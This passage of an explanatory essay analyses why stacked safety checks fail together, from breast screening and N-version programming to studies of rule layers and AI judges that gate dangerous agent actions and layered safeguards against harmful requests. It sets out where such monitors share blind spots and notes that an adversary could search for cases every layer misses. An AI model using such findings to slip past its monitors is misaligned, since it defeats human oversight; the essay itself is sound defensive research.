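The last term is the average decline in performance on the cases that reach people. Suppose that after some years of automation, people in the example fail on 10% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, up from 5% and 50%. They now fail on 4.5 of the 45 easy cases passed on and 48 of the 80 hard ones, so q is 42%. Of that, 9.5 points are the original failure rate, 24.3 come from the harder mix of cases and 8.2 from lost skill. The total is 52.5 failures, which is still far below the original 95 but about 10 more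 than if people had kept their skill.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same kind of case. The calculation above assumes that all hard cases are alike, but the 20 that automation resolves might be ones that people would also have resolved. If so, the remaining 80 include all 50 that people fail on. Even with no loss of skill, people's failure rate on hard cases would rise from 50% to 62.5%, and q would be 41.8%.

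So a q of about 42% could mean that people have lost skill or that they are getting the hardest of the hard cases. Records that divide cases only into "easy" and "hard" would barely distinguish these explanations. The clearest difference would be in the easy cases, where people would fail on 4.5 per batch if they had lost skill and 2.25 if they had not.

Strigini and colleagues warn of the same problem in breast screening. When readers do much worse on the cancers the tool fails to mark, the missing marks may be misleading them, or the class of cancers being studied may include some easy ones that readers and the tool both tend to find and some difficult ones that both tend to miss. Only dividing the cases more finely could show which explanation is right, and they doubt that this would always be feasible.

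Demographers call this unobserved heterogeneity. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) argued in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that however many attributes researchers consider, the people they group together will still differ in ways they have neglected. Those at highest risk die or leave first, which changes the makeup of the group, so its average risk can change differently from the risk of any individual in it.

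In oil exploration, for example, finding a given amount of oil had taken more and more drilling over the previous century. Companies probably found the largest and most accessible fields first, and the remaining oil may have become harder to find faster than geologists' knowledge grew, so the increase in drilling does not mean that geologists had become incompetent.

They also discuss cases in which progress looks like failure. In one, half of a population is frail and half robust, and the frail die at two and a half times the rate of the robust at every age. Doctors then halve everyone's death rate before the age of 24 and change nothing afterwards. With the rates in the paper, the share of people who reach 24 rises from 36% to 58%. But the death rate just after that age also rises, from 5.1% to 5.7% a year, because the additional survivors include many frail people who would previously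 have died as children. Paediatricians seem to be succeeding and doctors who treat older patients seem to be failing, although every older patient's chances are as good as ever. (The death rates are far higher than those of any modern country, to make the effect visible.)

The paediatricians' success increases the number of people who reach the later stage, whereas automation reduces it. In both, the later stage gets a harder mix of cases because the earlier stage has improved.

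Vaupel and Yashin add that random assignment does not remove the problem. Two groups may be identical at the start of a trial, but if the treatment affects who survives, the survivors will differ. Likewise, an airline could assign an autopilot to flights at random and still find that pilots on the automated flights failed on a larger share of the deviations they handled. The trial would give a fair comparison of total failures but not of pilot performance.

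Researchers should suspect hidden differences when the trend in a group does not match what they know about the individuals in it. For example, if pilots keep the same score year after year on a fixed set of simulator exercises but fail on a growing share of the cases their autopilot leaves them, harder cases are a likelier explanation than declining skill.

### The Will Rogers phenomenon

Moving cases from one group to another can change both groups' averages. According to a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, people who left Oklahoma for California during the Great Depression raised the average intelligence of both states. Both averages would rise if the migrants were below Oklahoma's average and above California's.

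Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, found the same pattern in lung cancer. They compared patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group, both overall and in each of the three main stages. But new kinds of scan had revealed spread in the later patients that doctors would previously have missed, which moved many of them from a "good" stage to a "bad" one.

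The patients who moved had a worse outlook than the others in the good stage but a better one than those already in the bad stage. Moving them therefore raised the survival rate in both stages without changing any patient's outcome. When Feinstein and colleagues classified everyone by symptoms, which the new scans could not alter, survival in the two periods was similar.

*What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* examines how thoroughly surgeons check the lymph nodes of lung cancer patients, and the use of that thoroughness to judge surgeons. A more thorough check finds hidden cancer in the nodes and moves those patients into the group with known spread. Survival then improves in both groups, which looks like evidence that thoroughness saves lives. Moving patients between groups doesn't change survival across all patients, so the paper gives weight to the lack of a clear overall benefit in early-stage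 disease.

Totals can also mislead, for other reasons. Overall survival rose in the lung cancer study partly because the later patients' survival was counted from a more favourable point in their illness. Comparing T before and after automation likewise requires counting the same kinds of anomaly from the same point.

In a handover chain, the two groups are the cases that automation closes and the cases that people handle. In one example, 1,000 new anomalies include 800 easy cases, 100 middling ones and 100 hard ones. At first, automation closes only the easy cases and gets 0.5% of them wrong. People handle the rest and fail on 10% of the middling cases and 50% of the hard ones. The organisation then lets automation close the middling cases too, and automation gets 3% of those wrong.

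| | Automation closes easy cases only | Automation also closes middling cases |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 7 of 900 (0.8%) |
| People's failures | 60 of 200 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Total failures | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) |

Both failure rates rise, but fewer anomalies get through in total. The middling cases are harder than automation's other cases and easier than the people's other cases, so moving them from people to automation raises both averages. In the lung cancer study, the move changed only a label. Here it also changes who handles the case, and the total falls because automation handles middling cases better than people do. If the organisation reversed the decision, people and automation would both appear to improve, but seven more anomalies in every 1,000 would get through.

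## How often different layers miss the same cases

A second layer helps most when it catches what the first one misses. In the example of 1,000 anomalies, multiplying the two layers' individual miss rates gave only a quarter of the actual rate at which both missed the same anomaly. This calculation usually gives too low a figure because the cases one layer misses are not a random sample. Faint or unusual faults, for example, are often hard for both people and machines to detect.

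This overlap can't be calculated from solo miss rates. If two layers miss 11% and 5% of cases on their own, their joint miss rate could be anything from zero to 5%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks for AI agents, such as one that directs a care robot, and the same limit applies. Each check covers a different danger, so a plan is safe only if all three succeed. Calculating the exact probability of that requires each check's success rate given that the earlier ones succeeded. Separate success rates give only a lower bound. For example, three checks that each succeed 99% of the time will all succeed at least 97% of the time, however their failures overlap.

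### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped to make layers independent by having people write them separately. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 runs, and failed independently, two would fail together in about three runs per million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

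By the mid-1980s engineers were relying on separately written programs to expose each other's faults. The Airbus A310 used two to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the aircraft's system disconnected and the railway's signals turned red. This check could catch a fault in one program but would have missed an identical fault in both. Some engineers argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

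In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

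Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed. Even if every program had failed on 1% of cases, a higher rate than any of them had, eight would fail on the same case by chance in only about one in 5,000 such experiments. Ganssle quotes the researchers' conclusion, which rejects the independence model at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

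The programmers were mostly students with little work experience, and they wrote only one kind of program. But when asked in a questionnaire which parts of the task had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers, which suggests a cause that isn't specific to students.

### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that differences in difficulty are enough to make programs fail together. They imagined a large population of programmers and let θ(x) be the share whose programs would fail on input x. If a project picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x) squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

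**joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)**

The first term is the product of the two solo rates. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs across inputs. A variance can't be negative, so the joint rate is never below the product, and the two are equal only if practically every input is equally hard.

The 900 easy and 100 hard anomalies of the previous section show how large the second term can be. People miss 5% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 9.5% overall. Suppose two such people each check every case without conferring. Multiplying their overall failure rates predicts that both will miss 0.9% of cases. But they both miss 0.25% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones, which comes to 2.7% of all cases, three times the prediction.

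A majority vote can fail more often than a single program. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, one program picked at random fails on it 60% of the time, but a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time. Adding a backup layer avoids this problem because it can only reduce the number of misses.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller (1989), extends the model to versions developed by different methods. The inputs that are hard for one method may then be easy for another. If θA and θB are the two methods' failure rates on each input, then:

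**joint failure rate = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)**

The covariance identity behind the rising human failure rate also applies to two programs. If they use different methods, the covariance can be negative, and both then fail on the same case less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common. Method A fails on 10% of the first kind and 2% of the second, while method B fails on 2% of the first and 10% of the second. Each method fails on 6% of cases overall, so multiplying the overall rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.36%. If the failures are independent within each kind, the actual joint rate is only 0.2%.

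Designers can therefore do better than independence, but only by finding methods with opposite weaknesses. Combining a person with a machine did not achieve this in the trial with 1,053 testers, where people blocked a smaller share of the commands the classifier had missed than of all commands. The two models also describe the average result for pairs chosen at random, as *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) points out, so any particular pair may do better or worse.

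### The two-layer formula

When two layers have examined the same cases, one number can describe how far their misses overlap. It is φ (phi), the correlation between the two records of misses. It is 0 if the layers miss cases independently, positive if they tend to miss the same ones, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. For layers with solo miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate as:

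**joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))**

With miss rates of 11% for the automation and 5% for the person, the square root is 0.068, so a joint miss rate of 2.2% gives a φ of 0.24. That correlation would count as weak in many fields, but here it makes the joint miss rate four times the product of the two individual rates.

For the same positive φ, multiplying two layers' solo miss rates underestimates their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the solo rates are small, which is also when designers are most tempted to multiply. If each layer misses 10% of cases and φ is 0.1, both miss 1.9%, about twice the 1% that multiplying gives. If each misses only 1%, both miss about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the product of 0.01%.

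Comparing φ between pairs needs care because φ can reach 1 only if both layers in a pair have the same solo miss rate. The automation above misses 110 anomalies and the person misses 50, so the person must catch at least 60 of the anomalies the automation misses, and the highest possible φ for that pair is 0.65. Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often three or more layers fail together. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single correlation could capture how the chance of joint failure varies from one input to another.

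### Allowances for common causes

Engineers often have to estimate joint failures before they have enough data to measure them. For redundant equipment, the standard tool is the beta factor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, cites IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, and describes the factor as the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause disables the others too. That cause could be flooding, a shared power supply or a design fault.

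If each of two channels fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures has a common cause, then:

**joint failure rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

If each channel fails in 1% of cases (p) and 10% of those failures have a common cause (β), both channels fail together in about 0.108% of cases, 0.1% from common causes and 0.008% by coincidence. That is about eleven times the 0.01% found by multiplying the two failure rates. Common causes also limit the gain from better equipment. Making both channels ten times as reliable would reduce the product a hundredfold, but the joint failure rate would fall only about tenfold.

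Nuclear safety analysts make a similar allowance for people. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. The analyst chooses a level by judging how closely the actions are linked, for example by time, place or the people involved. The formulas give the chance of a second error after a first, where N is the error rate for the second action alone. The table applies them to two people who each err 1% of the time, and adds the φ that would produce the same result.

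| Dependence | Second error rate after a first error | With N = 1% | Both err | Equivalent φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6.0% | 0.06% | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15.1% | 0.15% | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50.5% | 0.51% | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% | 1 |

Even low dependence makes joint errors six times as common as multiplication predicts. The formulas also imply that a more careful checker reduces joint errors only slightly. If the second person's solo error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, their error rate after a first error would fall only from 6.0% to 5.1% at low dependence, and from 50.5% to about 50% at high dependence. Reducing what the two actions have in common would help more. The fractions rest largely on expert judgement, so they are useful for avoiding a default assumption of independence, but the overlap still needs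 to be measured.

### A bound that needs independence

New designs still sometimes assume that layers make errors independently. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a chain for transcribing French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two AI models transcribe each page separately. The chain accepts a field, such as a name or an address, if they agree on it, and a person decides if they disagree. A silent error therefore requires both models to make the same mistake. Yi gives the product of their error rates, 0.087 × 0.044 or about 0.4%, as a strict upper bound on silent errors.

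That bound assumes that an error by one model doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Without this assumption, the two rates guarantee only that silent errors stay below 4.4%, the better model's own error rate. The bound has some slack because the models can misread the same field in different ways, and the disagreement then sends the field to a person. Even if both models misread the same field four times as often as the product of their rates predicts, the bound would still hold as long as no more than a quarter of those joint errors were identical. The rates Yi multiplies count wrong words, whereas the bound is about wrong fields.

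A second pair of models with its own human judge repeats the work, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results. Yi multiplies all four models' error rates to bound the final error rate at less than 1 in 25,000. On a test page with about 380 fields, two errors remained.

Both errors came from unclear print. In the name "Taibout", a hyphen at a line break looked like a faded letter. Three of the four models read the same extra letter, and a person chose that reading when the fourth model disagreed. In "Douvillé", the accent had faded to a dot. Three models left out the accent, the fourth skipped the whole entry, and the reviewer didn't notice. Yi acknowledges that ambiguous print breaks the independence assumption. The formula also leaves out mistakes by the human judges, who contributed to both errors.

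On a larger set, Yi checked 60 of the fields that the models had agreed on and found no errors. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to confirm an error rate of 0.4%. Even if 5% of the accepted fields were wrong, about one in 20 samples of 60 fields would contain no errors.

### Rules and AI judges

Yang's study measures how far such independence holds for the safety gates around AI agents. It uses 560 agent actions that a gate should block, such as exposing passwords or deleting data. One of the five layers compares the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns. The other four are AI models, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, that read the text and give a verdict.

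| Pair | Solo miss rates | Product | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The judge in the first pair misses 59 actions. The rule layer misses 7 of those (12%), close to its overall miss rate. A second judge misses 29 of the same 59 (49%), nearly five times its overall miss rate. The φ coefficient is 0.43 for the two judges and just below zero for the rule layer and the first judge.

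To compare stacks with different solo rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

**multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)**

Here g is the geometric mean of the solo miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Two independent layers score 2. Two layers that each miss the same 10% of cases score 1, because the second adds nothing. The two judges above score 1.32, and the rule layer paired with the judge scores 2.06. If the solo rates differ, even complete overlap gives a score above 1, so Yang reports the score for complete overlap, which is the minimum possible, beside each result.

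Each pair of judges was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rule layer paired with one judge was equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A fifth judge from another company, DeepSeek, overlapped with the other four about as much as they overlapped with one another.

The judges miss some of the same cases because those cases are hard for all of them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted misses. The rest is not necessarily due to a particular blind spot that the judges share, because a rough measure of difficulty would also leave some of the overlap unexplained.

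### Why a better solo score may add nothing

The judges can also escalate an action for human review. If escalations count as misses, each group of three judges misses 19 to 32 of the 560 actions. The rule layer catches 17 to 28 of those, while the fourth judge catches 0 to 13, even though two of the four judges, used alone, have miss rates more than a percentage point lower than the rule layer's.

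Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's solo miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but did not improve the stack. In the set of actions where the pack helped the rule layer most, all four judges had already caught every dangerous action that the pack newly caught. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own but caught two or three of those that each group of judges missed.

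The same effect appears in the breast-screening model of Strigini and colleagues, where improving the tool on easy cancers barely helped the human reader. Yang's finding of no added coverage applies to only one pack of rules, so other additions could do better. But one such case shows that a layer's accuracy on its own doesn't reliably predict what it will add.

Even if two layers fail independently, one that misses half of all dangerous actions will let through about half of those the other layer misses. On 87 dangerous actions from cloud and other systems that the standard rules did not cover, the rule layer missed 53%. On those actions, a rule layer with a judge no longer had a consistent advantage over two judges, and Yang withdrew a general claim that it did.

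### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges escalated between 2 and 17 each. The study had no human reviewers, so Yang scored every result twice, counting escalations once as catches and once as misses.

GPT-5.5 wrongly allows 1.4% of dangerous actions and escalates another 8.4% to a reviewer. If the reviewer fails to stop a fraction q of the escalated actions, the total miss rate is T = 0.014 + 0.084 × q. Counting escalations as catches assumes a perfect reviewer (q = 0) and gives 1.4%. Counting them as misses assumes the reviewer stops none of them (q = 1) and gives 9.8%. A reviewer who missed 20% of them would bring the total to 3.1%.

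Yang lists five conclusions that reversed with the scoring rule:

| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's solo miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Actions GPT-5.5 catches when added to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers in a pair with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
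| Comparisons in which the rule layer and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

In every comparison that changed, counting escalations as catches had favoured the judge that escalated most. Some of these changes narrowed a lead without reversing the order. GPT-5.5 still has the lowest miss rate of the four judges under the stricter rule, but its lead shrinks from about nine percentage points to one.

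Whether escalations count as misses or catches also affects which stack looks best. If they count as misses, all four judges together miss 19 actions, while the rule layer with any single judge misses between 7 and 14. If they count as catches, the four judges miss 5, fewer than most pairs that include the rule layer. An organisation would need to know how its own reviewers perform before choosing a stack.

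### How far the result reaches

Yang found no detectable tendency for the rule layer and the judges to miss the same cases, but joint misses were too rare to establish that the layers are independent. Before collecting most of the final verdicts, Yang registered a test that required the odds of a miss by one layer to change by less than a factor of two when the other layer missed. None of the four pairs passed, and three had too little data to pass even if the layers had been perfectly independent. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval for the change ran from about a third to ten times the odds.

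Yang also developed the rule layer, and the test actions come from the same project. The project's developers had added rules after seeing some of those actions. On 558 risky pieces of code from another team, every layer missed most cases. When the rule layer was paired with another layer, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

The error rates of individual layers were less stable than the overlap between their misses. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with the older Sonnet 4.6, that model missed 21 dangerous actions and flagged 76 harmless ones. During the main test, the provider had also answered some requests for one Claude model with an older version, mostly without notice. Despite these changes, the judges' misses still overlapped strongly with each other and little with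 those of the rules.

No adversary adapted to the layers in these tests. An adversary can search for cases that all the layers miss, so a low joint miss rate on a fixed set of cases does not guarantee a low rate under attack.

### From separate tests to a working chain

Even a careful measurement of overlap can answer the wrong question. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around language models, including a filter, a classifier and a prompt that encourages refusals. They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

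| Quantity | How to measure it | What it tells a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Test each safeguard separately, with wording adapted to it | Whether the same harmful requests can get past both |
| Joint failure | Give both safeguards identical inputs | Whether both miss the same input |
| Failure of the assembled chain | Test the whole chain as it will run | How much gets through in use |

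The formula with φ applies only to joint failure on identical inputs.

The researchers found no evidence that any pair of safeguards had more failures in common than differences between the requests would explain. When they tested the safeguards separately, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65 for every pair that did not include the strongest one. When they ran the same test twice with no safeguard, the two sets of results had an average φ of 0.62. Some requests succeed more readily than others whether or not there is a safeguard, and this raises φ in both cases.

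Two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 inputs, so their results were just those of the unprotected model. They therefore had a φ of 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected system in every such comparison to expose safeguards that do nothing.

The team also used the separate tests to predict how much the assembled chain would let through, assuming that a harmful request would succeed only if it had got past every safeguard individually. The six safeguards other than the strongest let through 57%, compared with a predicted 47%. Four pairs of safeguards also let through more than predicted, by 7 to 9 percentage points. With the strongest safeguard included, only about 2% got through, too little for a useful comparison. On a second model that refuses more readily, the six safeguards let through 6.3%, compared with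 a predicted 1.3%.

Random variation between test runs probably explains much of the gap between the predicted and actual success rates for the pairs. With no safeguard, 74% of requests succeeded in a single run. The correlation between runs was φ = 0.62, so the same request would succeed in both of two runs only about 67% of the time. Combining two separate tests would therefore predict a 67% success rate for a system with no protection, when the true rate is 74%. For three of the four pairs, the predicted rate was 65% to 67% and the actual rate was 72% to 76%. People's performance also varies from day to day, so matching up misses from separate sessions could likewise make a pair of human checkers look better than it is.

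When the team tested each safeguard alone on 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled chain refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Chance can't explain this increase. Two of the safeguards change the model's instructions or its input, so the layers in the chain were not responding to the same material as in their separate tests.

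## When automation makes the people behind it worse

Automation leaves people the harder cases, and it can also make them worse at their work. In the earlier example of 900 easy and 100 hard anomalies, automation resolved 875 and passed 45 easy cases and 80 hard ones to people. Suppose that after some years people fail on 20% of easy cases, up from 5%, and on 70% of hard ones, up from 50%.

| | Cases passed on | Failures with the old skill | Failures after the decline |
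|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 2.25 (5%) | 9 (20%) |
| Hard | 80 | 40 (50%) | 56 (70%) |
| All | 125 | 42.25 (33.8%) | 65 (52%) |

People failed on 9.5% of cases when they handled everything. The harder mix of cases raises that rate to 33.8%, and the decline in skill raises it to 52%. Even so, 65 failures is well below the 95 that people let through before automation.

The size of the decline depends on the cases used to measure it. The decline is 18.2 percentage points on the passed-on cases. On a test with the original mix of 900 easy and 100 hard cases, the same people would fail on 250, or 25%, so the decline would be 15.5 points.

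### How much decline the gain can absorb

The chain now has a margin of 30 failures before it does worse than people did alone. That margin would be gone if people's skill declined further until they failed on 76% of the cases passed to them, the break-even rate from the earlier calculation. It would also be gone if automation made silent errors on 30, or 3.4%, of the 875 cases it keeps. Before people's skill declined, the margin was 52 failures.

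Lost skill does the most harm when the automation breaks down. People then face all 1,000 anomalies and let 250 through, instead of the 95 they would have let through had they kept their skill. If the automation were down for about 16% of anomalies, the chain would do no better than skilled people working alone.

### Relying on automation that is usually right

People who supervise reliable automation tend to check it less. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on this complacency in 2010 and concluded that it appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

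Complacent operators can cancel the whole gain from automation by overlooking its silent errors. Suppose the automation in the example wrongly closed 40 of its 875 cases. If attentive operators corrected 30 of those errors, the chain would let through 75 anomalies, including the 10 silent errors they missed. If complacent operators corrected none, it would let through 105, more than people did alone.

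Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured how much wrong advice misleads professionals. They gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause, alone or together. The clinicians decided which of three treatments to give. Each clinician handled three patients without help and then six with help from an AI model that scored the likelihood of each disease.

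One group of 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions. When the model was wrong, they made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working unaided. They gave more unnecessary treatments and omitted more necessary ones.

### When automation withholds its advice

One remedy is to hide the predictions that are likely to mislead. The other 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction, which the researchers could identify because they knew the correct diagnoses. The researchers also withheld a few correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld, to imitate a real system's mistakes.

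| Decisions where the system would withhold its advice | Clinician alone | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was unnecessary | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Did not treat when treatment was necessary | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice removed almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still omitted necessary treatments about as often as when they saw wrong advice. Although the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral meant the model was giving no opinion, Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a sign that the disease was absent. The diseases the model did score may also have come to mind more easily.

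The rise in omitted treatments, from 31% to 42%, is statistically significant, but every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice during the survey could explain part of it. Neither could explain the difference in unnecessary treatments between the two groups with AI, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random.

Familiarity with such tools may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool in practice, omitted treatments rose by only 2 percentage points when the system withheld advice, compared with 13 points among the rest. But that group also contained more men, more older clinicians and more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these factors' effects.

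In the example of 125 passed-on cases, a rise of 11 points would add about 14 failures to the 42 that people let through with their old skill. The total of 56 would not by itself undo the gain. The result matters more for how organisations predict a chain's performance. Researchers commonly test the person and the model separately, then calculate their combined performance. They assume that a person who receives a deferred case behaves as if no AI were involved, which was not true of these clinicians.

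### Rare targets

People can also get worse at finding things when those things are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched images of luggage for target objects. Reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets they missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

This happens partly because people become more willing to answer that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that when targets are rare, people detect a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms. They look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that it contains no target.

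Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later examined all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in ordinary work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for miss rates as high as 30%.

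Because the cancers were the same, a harder case mix cannot explain the result. But the setting changed along with the rarity, because radiologists in the special session knew they were taking part in a study. The experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not show the effect. Even novices were no more likely to miss lesions when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

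Automation can make anomalies rarer or more common in a person's work, depending on how the layers fit together. In the earlier example of 1,000 anomalies among 10,000 events, 10% of what an unaided person sees is real. The three arrangements change that share as follows:

| Arrangement, automation first | Events the person checks | Real anomalies among them |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | 9,020 | 110 (1.2%) |
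| Handover | 460 | 100 (22%) |
| Confirmation | 980 | 890 (91%) |

The backup is therefore the arrangement most exposed to this effect, because the person checks thousands of events that the automation has let pass, and hardly any are real anomalies. A solo test in which 10% of events were anomalies could overstate how well that person would perform in the chain. In the handover, the automation removes most of the harmless events, so the effect would help the person.

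### When most of the passed-on cases are alike

Classifying the passed-on cases raises a related problem, and here an experiment found errors in the opposite direction. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied "learning to defer", methods in which a model learns which cases to leave to a person. It found that these methods can leave people with a very uneven set of cases.

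In a collection of chest X-rays, for example, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the researchers set three such methods to pass on about 10% of all images, the methods passed on between 38% and 48% of the images that showed one. The researchers also trained models to sort galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", and made one class progressively rarer in the training data. With two of the three methods, that class's share of the passed-on images rose from about half to about 90%. With the third, it reached 67%.

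To find out how such imbalance affects people, the team recruited 300 members of the public online and kept the results of 226, excluding those who left the experiment's browser tab more than once. Each person classified 150 galaxy images that one of the methods had passed on. One group received equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth images, another received 90% smooth images, and the third received 90% non-smooth images. All three groups received images from the same two pools, and nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

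People were less accurate on a class of images when it was in the majority. They classified 72% of smooth images correctly in the balanced set but 62% when most images were smooth. The odds of classifying a non-smooth image correctly were 1.9 times as high in the balanced set as in the mostly non-smooth set.

These results allow the same split between case mix and decline as the 125 passed-on cases. Participants with the balanced set got 75% right overall and 72% right on smooth images, which implies about 78% on non-smooth ones. Had the other groups performed equally well on each class, the change in mix alone would have produced the scores in the middle column:

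| Set of images | Expected from the change in mix | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 73% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 77% | 66% |

The mix of images explains little of the fall in scores, and in the non-smooth set it should have raised the score slightly. The remaining gaps of about 8 and 11 percentage points come from people doing worse on the same kind of image.

These are raw averages. The overall difference between the groups was not significant in the team's statistical model, which weights the two classes equally, so gains on the rare class offset losses on the common one. The total failure rate instead weights every case equally, so a loss on 90% of cases outweighs a similar gain on 10%.

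Pesenti and colleagues think the participants expected a more even mix. Students sometimes abandon a correct answer in a multiple-choice exam because they have chosen the same letter several times in a row, and something similar may have happened with the galaxies. The team's data supports this explanation: in the uneven sets, people who switched to the other answer were more likely to be wrong if they had just given a long run of identical answers.

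That evidence is weaker than it looks. In the mostly smooth set, people wrongly called about 51 of the 135 smooth images (38%) non-smooth. Only 15 images in the set were non-smooth, so fewer than a quarter of all "non-smooth" answers could have been right. Long runs were mostly of "smooth" answers, so ending one typically meant answering "non-smooth", which was usually wrong. Accuracy after long runs could therefore fall even if participants paid no attention to runs.

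The drop on the majority class does not depend on that explanation, but it may not occur among professionals. Radiologists know that cancer is rare and often receive some feedback, while the participants in the galaxy experiment had no reason to expect that nine in ten images would belong to one class. This difference could explain why rarity led to more misses in the hospital but not in the experiment.

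Both sets of results challenge the assumption that a person's chance of failing on a case does not depend on which other cases the automation passes on. The formula q = E[ab] / E[a] treats b(x), the chance that a person fails on case x, as fixed while a designer adjusts a(x), the chance that the automation passes that case on. If changing a also changes b, a policy that looks best on people's past results may not be best in use. The earlier calculation of how 1,053 testers would perform behind Claude Code's classifier relies on the same assumption, since those testers never saw the smaller set of commands the classifier would have left them.

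As a remedy, Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that the passed-on cases may be uneven, or building the effect into the method that selects those cases. Their experiment did not test either idea.

### Lost skill

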